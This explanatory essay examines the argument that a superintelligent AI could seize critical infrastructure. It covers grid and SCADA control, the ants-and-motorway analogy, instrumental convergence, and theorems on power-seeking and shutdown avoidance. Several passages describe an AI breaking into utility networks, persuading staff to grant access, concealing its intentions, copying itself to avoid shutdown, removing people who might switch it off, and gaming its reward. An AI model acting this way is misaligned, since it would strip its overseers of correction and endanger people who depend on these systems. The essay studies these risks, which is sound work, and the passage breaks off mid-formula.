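# Superintelligent AI and the loss of control over critical infrastructure: the ant-and-motorway analogy, the resource argument and the question of pace

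## The claim and its parts

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including strategy, research and engineering. Some researchers and politicians argue that such an AI could take critical infrastructure out of human hands, including electricity, water, telecommunications, transport, finance, health care and any other system whose failure quickly endangers a society. They say it could do this without hostility, harming people because it needed the resources they live on for another purpose, much as road builders destroy an anthill without hating ants. Many of them add that the change could come too suddenly for anyone to reverse it.

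People who reject the claim often reject different parts of it, so it helps to set it out as premises:

1. People will build AI far more capable than themselves.
2. That AI may pursue goals that differ from theirs.
3. Pursuing those goals takes resources and control that people depend on.
4. The AI could gain control of essential systems.
5. People could not correct this in time.

If all five hold, people may lose systems they need to stay alive, even though nobody set out to deprive them.

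*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits a related argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole chain, so moderate doubts compound. If each of the five premises above has a conditional probability of 80 per cent, the probability of the chain is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent; at 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. The chain is only one route to disaster, so the total risk could be higher even if this figure is low.

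### The premises one by one

Sources differ on how capable the AI would have to be. *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants work towards superintelligence halted, describes AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds the ability to act in the physical world. Carlsmith requires only that the AI outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion, and that it make plans and accurately understand what it would gain from power over people. The argument could then apply well before anyone built a superintelligence. Measurements and models of AI progress are relevant to this premise, as are experts' forecasts.

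The second premise concerns misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want it to pursue. A system can pursue a goal without having feelings. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which steers towards a win and changes its plan whenever the opponent blocks it. A mismatch can arise because developers specify a goal that leaves out something they care about, or because training produces a goal other than the one they specified. MIRI illustrates the training problem with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but people evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a fair guide to nutrition before junk food existed. Tests and incidents in ordinary use show whether such mismatches occur in existing models, but it is a further inference that they would persist in far more capable ones.

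Loss of control may not require misalignment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, treat malfunction as a separate trigger and expect occasional malfunctions even if researchers solve alignment. Nielsen goes further, arguing that the danger lies in the power superintelligence confers, whether people or machines wield it. If Nielsen is right, refuting the second premise would remove one danger but leave another.

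The third premise concerns harm. MIRI describes several ways in which an AI with almost any goal might injure people. It could use up the water, energy and other resources they need, or build machinery so fast that waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable. It could also move against people because they might get in its way, for instance by building a rival AI. Using up resources and overheating the planet are collateral harm, meaning harm that an agent does not aim at but accepts or ignores while pursuing something else. If the AI removed potential opponents, however, it would be harming people deliberately, as a means, and the comparison with road builders would no longer fit. The evidence for this premise consists mainly of analogy and formal theory, above all instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to want the same means. Experiments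 in which an AI system can reach its goal by making someone else worse off add a little further evidence.

The fourth premise is separate from the third because an AI could want control of a grid without having a way into it. Stix and colleagues point to the setting in which people use an AI system, the channels through which it can act, and the actions it has authority to take. A utility might willingly grant broad access. If it didn't, an AI might break into the network or persuade an employee to open it. Past outages and cyberattacks, along with tests of what AI systems can do, are the best evidence on how far such access would reach.

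The fifth premise concerns what Carlsmith calls "correction", which means noticing that an AI is gaining power in unintended ways and stopping it. A laboratory that catches an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be hard to eradicate. MIRI expects no useful warning, because a superintelligence would conceal its intentions until it could strike decisively. Carlsmith thinks weaker systems would plausibly misbehave first, where people could catch them, but doubts that these warnings would be enough. Models of AI progress, records of how long repairs take, and detailed scenarios all bear on this premise. Expert judgement bears on all five premises, but it is not an independent check on the evidence, because experts draw on the same evidence as everyone else.

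### How operators run a grid or a water system

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the usual arrangement in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as valves, breakers and pumps, as distinct from office computers.

The basic unit of an infrastructure control system is the control loop. In a water system, a sensor measures the level in a tank and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level the operators want, and sends any command needed to an actuator, the device that does the physical work. If the actuator is a pump, it starts, the level rises, and the sensor takes its next reading. On a grid, the sensors measure quantities such as voltage and current, and the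 actuators include breakers, the heavy switches that connect and disconnect lines. These loops run continuously, in cycles of milliseconds to minutes.

A large utility has loops at many sites, often far apart. Staff in a control room supervise them through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects readings from the sites every few seconds or every minute and displays them on screens. Operators can also use the system to adjust set points, respond to alarms and send commands. Some equipment at the sites can act without instructions from the control room, such as a protective relay that disconnects a faulty line. Some utilities also keep a second control room in reserve.

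Operational technology used to run on specialised hardware and was isolated from other computers. Utilities have since linked much of it to their office networks so that managers can follow production and engineers can diagnose faults remotely. An intruder who breaks into an office computer may be able to use the same links to reach the pumps. NIST recommends firewalls, separate login details for the two networks, and a buffer network between them so that traffic never passes directly from one to the other. Some operators also install one-way gateways, which send readings out but block incoming commands.

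When automation fails, a well-designed system reduces it in stages. NIST describes a move from normal operation under full automation to emergency operation, in which operators do more of the work, and then to manual operation with no automation. Crews can open a valve or switch a breaker by hand, but they cannot replace every controller, because some processes need faster or more regular responses than people can reliably give. Manual operation also requires enough trained staff in the right places.

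An attacker can do damage without capturing every layer. False readings on control-room screens can lead operators to take the damaging step themselves. A small fault can also spread. In a scenario NIST describes, a grid loses the microwave links that carry its SCADA traffic. Without monitoring, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The resulting imbalance blacks out a wide area, including the water works and refineries that run on the grid's electricity.

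### What it means to lose a grid

The simplest way to lose control of an electricity grid is for it to stop working. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, a country in a blackout has lost control of its power supply even if nobody else has gained it. An AI far below superintelligence could cause a blackout just by disrupting the grid, as could a storm.

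A grid can also keep working under someone else's command. Suppose an intruder, human or artificial, obtains the control room's credentials and decides which districts get power. Households that still had power would notice nothing, and the operators might not notice either if their screens showed false readings. Chin and colleagues stress that control comes in levels. A utility might lose control of one substation and still run the rest. A change of operator is also not harmful in itself. A utility that lets an AI balance supply and demand has chosen to hand over part of the operation, and can take it back as long as its engineers have another way to do the job.

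In the worst case, people could not regain control of the grid. Engineers might be unable to find every copy of the AI in their equipment, or the AI might undo each repair. They might also depend on it so completely that nobody could balance supply and demand without it. They could then switch it off, but doing so would black out the country. Stix and colleagues call this dimension persistence, which includes the difficulty of both preventing the AI from doing further harm and halting the damage already under way. Cutting the AI off from the control room would end its commands, but it would not stop a cascade of failures that those commands had started.

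Published definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether recovery matters. As Stix and colleagues point out, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That could cover a coding assistant that deletes a database against instructions, even if its owner can switch it off a minute later. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The argument about superintelligence uses this stricter sense, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that affects them and have no clear way to regain that ability. A long blackout shows how much damage an outage does, but not that an AI could keep control of a grid while people tried to recover it.

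### Two meanings of "sudden"

Warnings of a sudden catastrophe can refer to a sudden rise in what AI can do or to a sudden loss of control. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers call a takeoff fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years or decades. Carlsmith distinguishes speed from several ideas often associated with it, including a break with past trends, one group pulling far ahead of the rest, and AI accelerating its own development. For example, AI ability could rise very quickly while following an existing trend, with no company pulling ahead of its competitors. Carlsmith also holds that serious risk could arise without any of these features.

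*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) distinguishes a decisive loss of control, which is an open and quick takeover, from an accumulative one, in which threats and weaknesses build up until some trigger causes control to be lost.

Even if an AI went from human level to far beyond it in three weeks, on servers with no connection to any utility, it would still have to learn how a grid works, gain access to it, and perhaps get new equipment built before it could run it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) treats rapid catastrophe as a chain in which intelligence has to yield knowledge and knowledge has to yield control. Each link may be fast (minutes to a couple of weeks) or slow (months to years). Where knowledge depends on physical trials, the fast route fails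 however intelligent the AI is. MIRI accepts part of this. An AI thinking 10,000 times faster than people would do nearly two centuries of thinking in a week, but it would not develop technology 10,000 times faster, because tests take time. However, MIRI argues that a very capable thinker would find ways to need fewer tests. Much of the disagreement over speed is about how far that is true.

In the opposite case, AI improves steadily for fifteen years, with no leap in ability in any single year, and utilities hand over demand forecasting, then balancing, then emergency switching. One morning the system stops accepting commands, and within minutes the operators have lost control of the grid. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* calls a situation of this kind a disaster waiting to happen, because equipment capable of catastrophe already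 exists and only a narrow authorisation keeps the AI from using it.

Humans might also lose control gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers gradual loss more likely than instantaneous loss. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), however, finds gaps in the accounts of gradual loss that make their forecasts rather unlikely.

People can correct a loss of control only if they notice it, agree on a response and carry it out before recovery becomes impossible. If AI ability rises slowly, researchers have longer to study failures in weaker systems. A utility that loses control slowly also has longer to train crews and maintain a way of running the grid without the AI, but only if its managers notice the loss. They may see only an improvement if each new task handed to the AI cuts costs without causing outages.

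## The comparison with ants and a motorway

In one version of the comparison, road builders destroy an anthill without hating ants. Other versions replace the road with a dam or a building, and in a few the ants are a resource as well as an obstacle.

### Where the comparison came from

H. G. Wells used ants in this way in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), a novel in which Martians invade England. In the chapter *The Man on Putney Hill*, a soldier hiding from the invaders says the invasion is not a war, any more than there is war between men and ants. He says ants build cities and have their own wars and revolutions until people want them out of the way. He adds that humans are "eatable ants", because the Martians want them for food.

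Around 1990 Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, asked whether people or "artilects", machines far more intelligent than people, would become the dominant species, and kept issuing such warnings through the 1990s. In the same period the physicist Michio Kaku used ants to explain why extraterrestrials have not made contact. In *Prof. Kaku's approach on why we haven't met intelligent E.T. life*, a forum member called Mentat recalls a taped lecture, tentatively dated to 1989, in which Kaku asked whether anyone who saw an anthill would bend down to teach the ants science and philosophy. In a version circulating by 2014, workers build a ten-lane superhighway next to an anthill, and Kaku asks whether the ants could understand what it is. No ants die in either story. They stand for beings too limited to interest a more advanced civilisation, or to recognise one.

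Kaku applied the highway analogy to AI in a 2016 interview with CNBC. *How Likely Is a "Terminator" Future?* (Dixon, 2016) reproduces the passage. Kaku imagined the internet becoming self-aware and concluding that humans were in the way, and compared this to people building a ten-lane highway, who would pave over an anthill without hating the ants. He did not expect this to become a serious question until the end of the century.

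By then two other physicists, Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, had told the story with a dam. Hawking's version appeared on 8 October 2015 in his answers to questions on Reddit, which Tegmark reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric green energy project need not be an "evil ant-hater" to flood a region with an anthill in it. Tegmark told almost the same story, including the green energy and the denial of being an "evil ant-killer", in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, an interview for the October 2015 issue of Scientific American. The issue date suggests that Tegmark gave the interview before Hawking's answers appeared, but Hawking had spent weeks composing them, according to UPI (2015). Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with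 risks from AI, and Hawking sat on its scientific advisory board. One may well have borrowed the dam from the other, but the dates do not show who used it first.

The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris gave the comparison a larger audience in a June 2016 talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He observed that people sometimes step over ants to avoid hurting them, but when ants get in the way of a goal such as putting up a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm" (quoted in Davey, 2016). He added that a machine could treat people with the same disregard whether or not it was conscious.

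Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the road version famous in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a 2018 documentary that GeekWire covered on its release. Kaku had applied the highway comparison to AI about two years earlier. In another interview, whose transcript Picciano posted, the interviewer recalls that Musk used to say an AI would treat people like house cats and later switched to anthills. The change matters because owners want their cats around. Musk also described the anthill scenario as "a risk not a prediction".

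Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had made a different argument in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that an AI need neither hate nor love you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". Here people are material, as they are for Wells's Martians. An obstacle can move, or the builder can go round it, but neither helps if the builder wants what the obstacle is made of. The argument is weaker if taken literally, because people are a poor source of material. Eight billion of them weigh roughly 500 million tonnes, less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass. An AI would gain much more from the land, water and energy that people use than from their bodies, unless it meant to use everything within reach.

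### The analogy as an argument

The road builders need a piece of ground for the motorway, and ants live on it. The builders can clear the ground and the ants cannot stop them. Sparing the colony would cost more than the builders are willing to spend on it, so they destroy it. In the AI version, a superintelligence takes the place of the builders, people take the place of the ants, and some resource that both need takes the place of the ground.

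A simple inequality shows how little the argument asks of the builders' attitude. Let *D* be the extra cost of a detour, *H* the harm that the direct route does to the ants, and *w* the weight the builders give to that harm. They take the detour only if

*w* × *H* > *D*.

Let *w* be the weight the motorway's builders give to the ants' survival. If they hated ants, *w* would be negative and they would go out of their way to crush anthills. If they are indifferent, *w* is zero and they will destroy the colony for any saving, however small. If they care a little, *w* is positive, but they will still destroy the colony if the detour is expensive enough.

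In *Killing the ants*, Carlsmith describes a household that did care a little about the ants that had got into the house. The residents put off killing them. They discussed how bad a slow poison would be for the ants, and whether crushing them would be more humane. In the end they poisoned the colony, partly because some of them feared an infestation that would be much harder to control. This differs from the road because the residents meant to kill the ants. It fits MIRI's suggestion that an AI might remove people because of what they could do to it later.

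Intelligence matters to the argument only as a source of power, and size does not matter in itself. A bulldozer driver can destroy an anthill without being clever.

The analogy does prove that serious harm requires no malice, because one real case is enough and road building supplies many. Hawking used it to make this point when answering a teacher whose students kept imagining an evil, Terminator-style machine. The teacher thought of AI as software that ruthlessly optimises a function people wrote. Hawking accepted most of this picture but pointed out that ruthless optimisation could be dangerous enough without malice.

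The analogy cannot prove that anyone will build a superintelligent AI, that the AI will care too little about people, or that it will win a conflict with them. It assumes all three, because the story starts with a crew that is already on site, has heavy machinery and is indifferent to ants. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, a 2017 essay that retells Hawking's version, cites several critics who questioned the first assumption. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared fear of superintelligence to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives were just around the corner. Some critics also objected that AI worked only on specific tasks, such as driving or winning a quiz show, but general-purpose models have since made that objection out of date. The analogy still gives no evidence of when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive. The essay's reply,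 in defence of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that the case for preparing early requires only that an intelligence explosion be possible, not that anyone can date it. That is a fair defence of preparing, but it gives no reason to think an intelligence explosion is likely.

Dixon calls the step from a program that adjusts itself to a machine that paves over humans "a leap of faith". Dixon is more worried about people handing critical systems to programs whose failures nobody can predict. Such a failure could also kill people, even if the program were not superintelligent and had no goal that conflicted with theirs. The two worries are compatible, but the motorway analogy fits only the worry about superintelligence, because a controller that misreads a sensor and opens the wrong breaker has not judged anyone's interests too minor to matter.

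### What people have done to other species

Human effects on other species are a real example of what the analogy describes, on a larger scale than one road. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research for governments, estimated in its 2019 *Global Assessment Report* that about 1 million of the world's roughly 8 million animal and plant species face extinction. IPBES ranked changes in land use, chiefly the expansion of farming, as the direct cause that had harmed nature most on land and in fresh water since 1970. It also estimated that more than 500,000 land species have too little habitat to survive in the long term unless people restore some of it.

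Few farmers who clear a forest want its frogs to die out. The record of extinctions therefore supports the analogy's main point, that harm doesn't require malice, and shows that unintended harm is common when one species has far more power than the rest.

People also endanger species through overexploitation, which means hunting, fishing, logging or gathering them faster than they can recover. *The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers* (2016), by Sean Maxwell and colleagues, covered 8,688 species that were threatened with extinction or close to it. Overexploitation affected 72 per cent of them, farming 62 per cent and urban development 35 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because many species face several threats. A species that loses its habitat to a farm is in the position of the ants under the road. One that people log or fish is closer to Yudkowsky's source of atoms,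 because people want the organism itself. Occasionally people have tried to get rid of an animal. Tasmania's government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines, striped marsupial predators, between 1888 and 1909 because farmers blamed them for killing sheep.

The same record is also evidence against the bleakest reading of the analogy. On the IPBES estimate, about seven in eight species are not facing extinction, even after centuries of human dominance. Governments have also given some form of protection to about 17 per cent of the world's land, often blocking farms, mines and roads that someone wanted to build. In terms of the inequality, people sometimes give other species enough weight to justify the detour.

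These percentages can't be used as probabilities for AI. They reflect the behaviour of one dominant species, humans, which has evolved sympathies, wants a limited amount of land and needs much the same air and water as its neighbours. A superintelligence might care more about people than people care about frogs, or not at all. It might also want far more land and energy than farmers do.

### Ways in which people are not like ants

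Ants have survived all of this in enormous numbers. Patrick Schultheiss, Sabine Nooten and colleagues estimated in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022) that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, and that they outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined. The objection is that if people are to a superintelligence as ants are to people, then people might lose some homes but survive.

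Wells's soldier answers this objection. "If we were the size of ants we might pull through," he says, but cities, ships and railways are too bulky. An ant colony can live in a roadside verge without public services, but a city of 5 million people needs pumping stations, substations and daily food deliveries. If an AI took the electricity for its own use, most of the residents would have nowhere to go. The objection is a good one against inferring human extinction from the ant analogy, but it is much weaker against the claim that people could lose infrastructure they need to stay alive.

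People also make AI systems, whereas ants had no part in making people. If ants had been able to shape the human brain so that hurting an ant caused people pain, road crews would go round anthills. Developers have something like that opportunity, since they choose what a model learns from and which behaviour to reward. Hawking conceded this serious difference, telling another questioner that designed AI "can in principle have any drives or goals". He still expected a very intelligent AI to seek survival and resources as a means to whatever goal it had, but that claim rests on theory, and the ant analogy does not support it.

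Whether the difference protects people depends on how well training works. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, which are mostly devoted to their owners. But breeders can watch each generation grow up and avoid breeding from the dogs that bite, and no dog could ever stop them. The comparison with road builders fails if developers can reliably give a superintelligence enough concern for people. Otherwise, having made the AI will give people little protection. Evidence about how trained systems behave, unlike evidence about ants, can help decide between these possibilities.

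People can also see the road coming. Unlike ants, they can read the plans, object to them, offer a deal, refuse a system access to the grid or cut off its power. These abilities are an advantage as long as people still control the equipment, but they might work against people after an AI has gained the upper hand. Carlsmith's housemates killed the ants because they expected worse trouble later, and an AI that expected people to switch it off could reason in the same way. Wells's soldier proposes to survive by seeming harmless, because he thinks Martians who have all they want won't hunt vermin. But people who give up every means of resistance also lose most of their bargaining power.

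### Trade with a more capable partner

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to the hope that a superintelligence would find people worth dealing with. In a 2023 essay of that name, Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, argues that ants could do many things people want. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, mend cracks in places no human hand can reach, or leave the kitchen when asked. A colony might do a day's work for a few dollars' worth of sugar. Grace therefore rejects the usual explanation, which is that ants have nothing people want and that people could take it if they had. People cannot get these services by stealing from ants, because the ants would have to do the work.

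Grace argues that people cannot trade with ants because the two have no common language. Nobody can explain a job to an ant colony or agree terms with it. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so the comparison with ants is no reason to expect trade between people and AI systems to fail.

Economists have a more general argument for trade between unequal partners, the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 1,000 circuits or inspect 100 valves, while a person can design 1 circuit or inspect 10 valves. The AI is better at both. But it gives up 10 circuits for each valve it inspects, while the person gives up only a tenth of a circuit. If the AI trades 5 circuits for each valve the person inspects, the person gets 50 circuits in an hour instead of making 1. The AI gets 10 valves inspected for 50 circuits, instead of giving up 100 to inspect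 them itself. Both gain, however large the AI's lead, as long as they would give up different numbers of circuits per valve.

In the argument, the AI's capacity is fixed, so every hour it spends on valves is an hour lost to circuits. An AI that can build more machines does not face this limit. If a machine can inspect those 10 valves with 5 units of energy, and a person doing the same work needs 100 units to live on, the AI will pay the person no more than 5 units. A wage of 3 or 4 units may still leave both of them better off than no trade at all, but the person starves. More generally, if a machine can do the work with less energy than a person needs to live on, the AI will not offer a wage that the person can survive on.

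Something similar happened to working horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that their number in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the arrival of the steam engine, because they were still needed for ploughing and short-distance haulage. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to fewer than 2 million by 1924. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to cover their feed.

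Unlike horses, people own land, power stations and shares, and could live on the income even if nobody wanted their labour. But that holds only as long as whoever has the most power respects their ownership. An AI that could take a power station would not need to pay rent for it. The strong can also force the weak to work, as people did with horses, rather than trade with them or steal from them.

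Trade is a more reasonable hope while AI systems still depend on human labour. An AI that needs crews to replace transformers and clear fallen trees from power lines has a reason to keep those crews alive and the water running, whatever it thinks of them. It loses that reason once machines can do the maintenance more cheaply.

### Choosing the animal

A speaker can support almost any conclusion by choosing between horses, dogs, house cats and ants. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues more broadly in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024) that people offer analogies as illustrations, but they and their audiences then treat them as arguments. A vivid comparison gives the impression that someone has a detailed and credible model of how future AI will behave, when nobody has one. Barnett also thinks many popular comparisons leave out what is distinctive about AI systems,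 which is that people deliberately shape them to fill roles in human society.

The complaint does not affect the claim that harm can occur without malice, because a single example is enough to establish it, even if someone went looking for that example. The complaint matters for claims about likelihood, because estimating from analogies how often a stronger party ruins a weaker one would require collecting cases without regard to their outcomes, and nobody chose the motorway example that way.

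In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses gorillas instead of ants, noting that their ancestors gave rise to the lineage that became human and that gorillas now have no future beyond what people allow them. This comparison avoids some of the problems with the ant analogy, because gorillas are intelligent and their own ancestors produced the stronger party, though not by design. It also matches loss of control more closely, because it does not depend on gorillas dying. Mountain gorillas have recovered to just over 1,000, thanks largely to rangers, vets and protected parks. But governments and conservationists chose to protect them, and the gorillas could not stop them from reversing that decision.

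### Instructing an obedient superintelligence

In all these comparisons the stronger party has purposes of its own. The computer scientist Conitzer drops this assumption in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), which imagines that ants had somehow obtained humans who did what the ants wanted, as the ants themselves understood it, and asks whether this would have gone well for the ants. Conitzer accepts that the analogy fails in other respects, since ants could never have brought this about and AI is a human creation, not a fellow product of evolution. The chapter sets aside whether such obedience is achievable and considers only what it would be like, through invented memoirs by humans serving ants.

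In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They do these jobs well and never study anything else. When a disease begins to kill the ants, the humans keep building bridges, because the ants had no concept of infection and could not have asked them to research it.

Giving the humans more freedom produces a different disaster. They get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the ants in order to spear them, and some ants get eaten first. AI systems have a similar known problem, in which they score highly on their reward in ways their designers never wanted. Conitzer adds that the ants could not have foreseen the farms or understood them even afterwards. People dealing with a real superintelligence might also never find out what had gone wrong. In stories about AI,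 by contrast, the blunder is usually one that any reader can spot, such as an order to make paperclips that ends with everything turned into paperclips.

Several of the memoirs restrict what the humans may do. If the humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is, but they cannot explain a fungus. If they may act only in ways the ants would recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from the nest but cannot use an antifungal drug. Both rules resemble safeguards that someone might reasonably want on a power grid, such as letting an AI only advise the operators, or take only the kinds of action they already take. Each rule prevents some surprises, but it would also rule out a remedy the operators could not understand, even if it was the only one that worked.

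In another memoir, humans may change anything except the anthill, which is sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants, which stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood such things would no longer be much like an ant.

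The analogy depends on a gap in understanding between superintelligent AI and people as wide as the one between people and ants. Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers imagine a smaller gap. If a superintelligence knew each subject only as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study, people could still judge its proposals with effort and help. Conitzer sees little reason to be confident that the gap would be that small, and takes the fact that quantum physics is still not intuitive after a century of work as a hint that human understanding has limits.

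Conitzer finds it more realistic that an AI could become dangerous through speed, scale or engineering skill while remaining inferior to people in other ways. Such a system might be unable to invent a new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. The operators of a grid could still explain to it what they wanted, and the methods that the memoirs call into question might work on it.

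## Theories of why an AI would take resources people need

The usual explanation for why an AI would take resources people need is that almost any ambitious goal requires some of them. On this view, even an AI built to cure a disease or prove a theorem could come into conflict with people over electricity or land, as road builders do with ants over ground.

### Three routes to harm without malice

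An AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible could harm people as a side effect, by diverting so much electricity to its computers that a city's water pumps stop. It could also use people's property, and even their bodies, as material for more computers. Or it could remove people because they might switch it off.

Different things would protect people in each case. An AI that stops the pumps as a side effect of taking their power would have no reason to take it if it could get power as easily elsewhere. An AI that wants the city's copper and steel would leave them alone only if other metal were easier to get. But an AI that expects people to switch it off has a reason to act against them even if it has all the energy and metal it can use.

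### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would have reasons to protect themselves, keep their goals as they are and gather resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, illustrate the reasoning with an AI that always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. There would be fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it or gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to resist both. It also has a reason to acquire steel and energy, because it could use them to make more paperclips.

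Bostrom named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue an aim that would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's examples were self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. The paper also defends the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If that is right, people cannot count on an AI to care about them just because it is intelligent.

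Instrumental convergence is a claim about broad outcomes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare it to predicting a game against a very strong chess program. An amateur cannot guess the program's next move but can be confident that it will win. Similarly, people might be unable to foresee a superintelligence's plans in detail and still expect them to include gathering resources.

Other writers drew more hopeful conclusions from similar premises. Mark Waser argued that cooperation and trade are convergent aims as well, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. The physicist Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to find out when an agent would leave people alone.

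### An agent that does not care about a region

The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one. An action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of every region, adds up the scores and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it gives the same score to every state that region could be in.

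Benson-Tilsen and Soares show why such an agent might take resources from a region even if it is indifferent to what happens there. Their argument uses what they call a cheap lunch, a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces new ones as well. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build and later return more than they took. An agent with enough spare resources to start a cheap lunch can do so without lowering its total score, and it does better by taking the extra resources if the best plan it could hope to carry out needs them.

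Suppose an AI's goal is to fill a desert with computers, and it is indifferent to what happens in a valley where a town stands. Covering the valley with solar panels takes 10 units of energy and returns 30. If the AI has 10 units to spare and can use another 20 in the desert, its best plan includes covering the valley. The townspeople's need for the land does not affect the plan, because what happens in the valley does not itself count toward the AI's goal.

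The model also provides an answer to Waser and Tipler. In it, the agent trades only when trade brings it more than taking the resources by force or other means. It leaves the region where people live alone only if it places some value on the state of that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that even this may not be enough, because the agent may gain more elsewhere by stripping the region of its resources.

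These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent knows how every action will turn out and finds the best plan without effort. It is not part of the world it acts on, and no rival plans against it. Regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, so pollution from one never spreads to another. Most importantly, the agent's indifference is itself an assumption. The proof shows what an indifferent agent would do with a town in its way, but not whether developers would build such an agent.

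### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do not assume any particular goal. They fix an environment and ask what the best behaviour would be under many different reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every state the agent could be in. They define the power of a state *s* as

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

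Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over reward functions, so a state has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many goals. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

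A small example shows why shutdown does badly by this measure. Suppose an agent can choose any of ten states and will stay there permanently. One is shutdown, and the other nine are different ways of carrying on. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, all ten are equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is best in 90 per cent of cases. If the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of the other nine states is worth 0.9 on average.

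Turner and colleagues reach their conclusion by rearranging rewards rather than drawing them at random. When the ten different rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the ten states in every possible way, the largest reward lands on shutdown in a tenth of the shuffles. In the other nine-tenths, the agent should avoid shutdown. Their theorems extend this reasoning to more complicated environments. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should usually avoid the ghosts, even under reward functions unrelated to the game's normal score. This is because being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities.

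Turner and colleagues conclude from this that such an agent would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could. They also conjecture, without proving it, that the agent would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They acknowledge that they have no formal account of when seeking power means disempowering someone else.

The theorems apply to perfectly optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended them to many agents that are not optimal. The theorems give every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, although developers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues accept this point but suspect that it may be hard to specify a reward that gives no bad incentive.

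The 90 per cent figure also leaves out the cost of resisting. Suppose people fight back, and this lowers the agent's average reward by *c* in each of the nine states where it carries on. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, resisting is best in a share of cases equal to

0.9 − *c* + *c*¹⁰/10.

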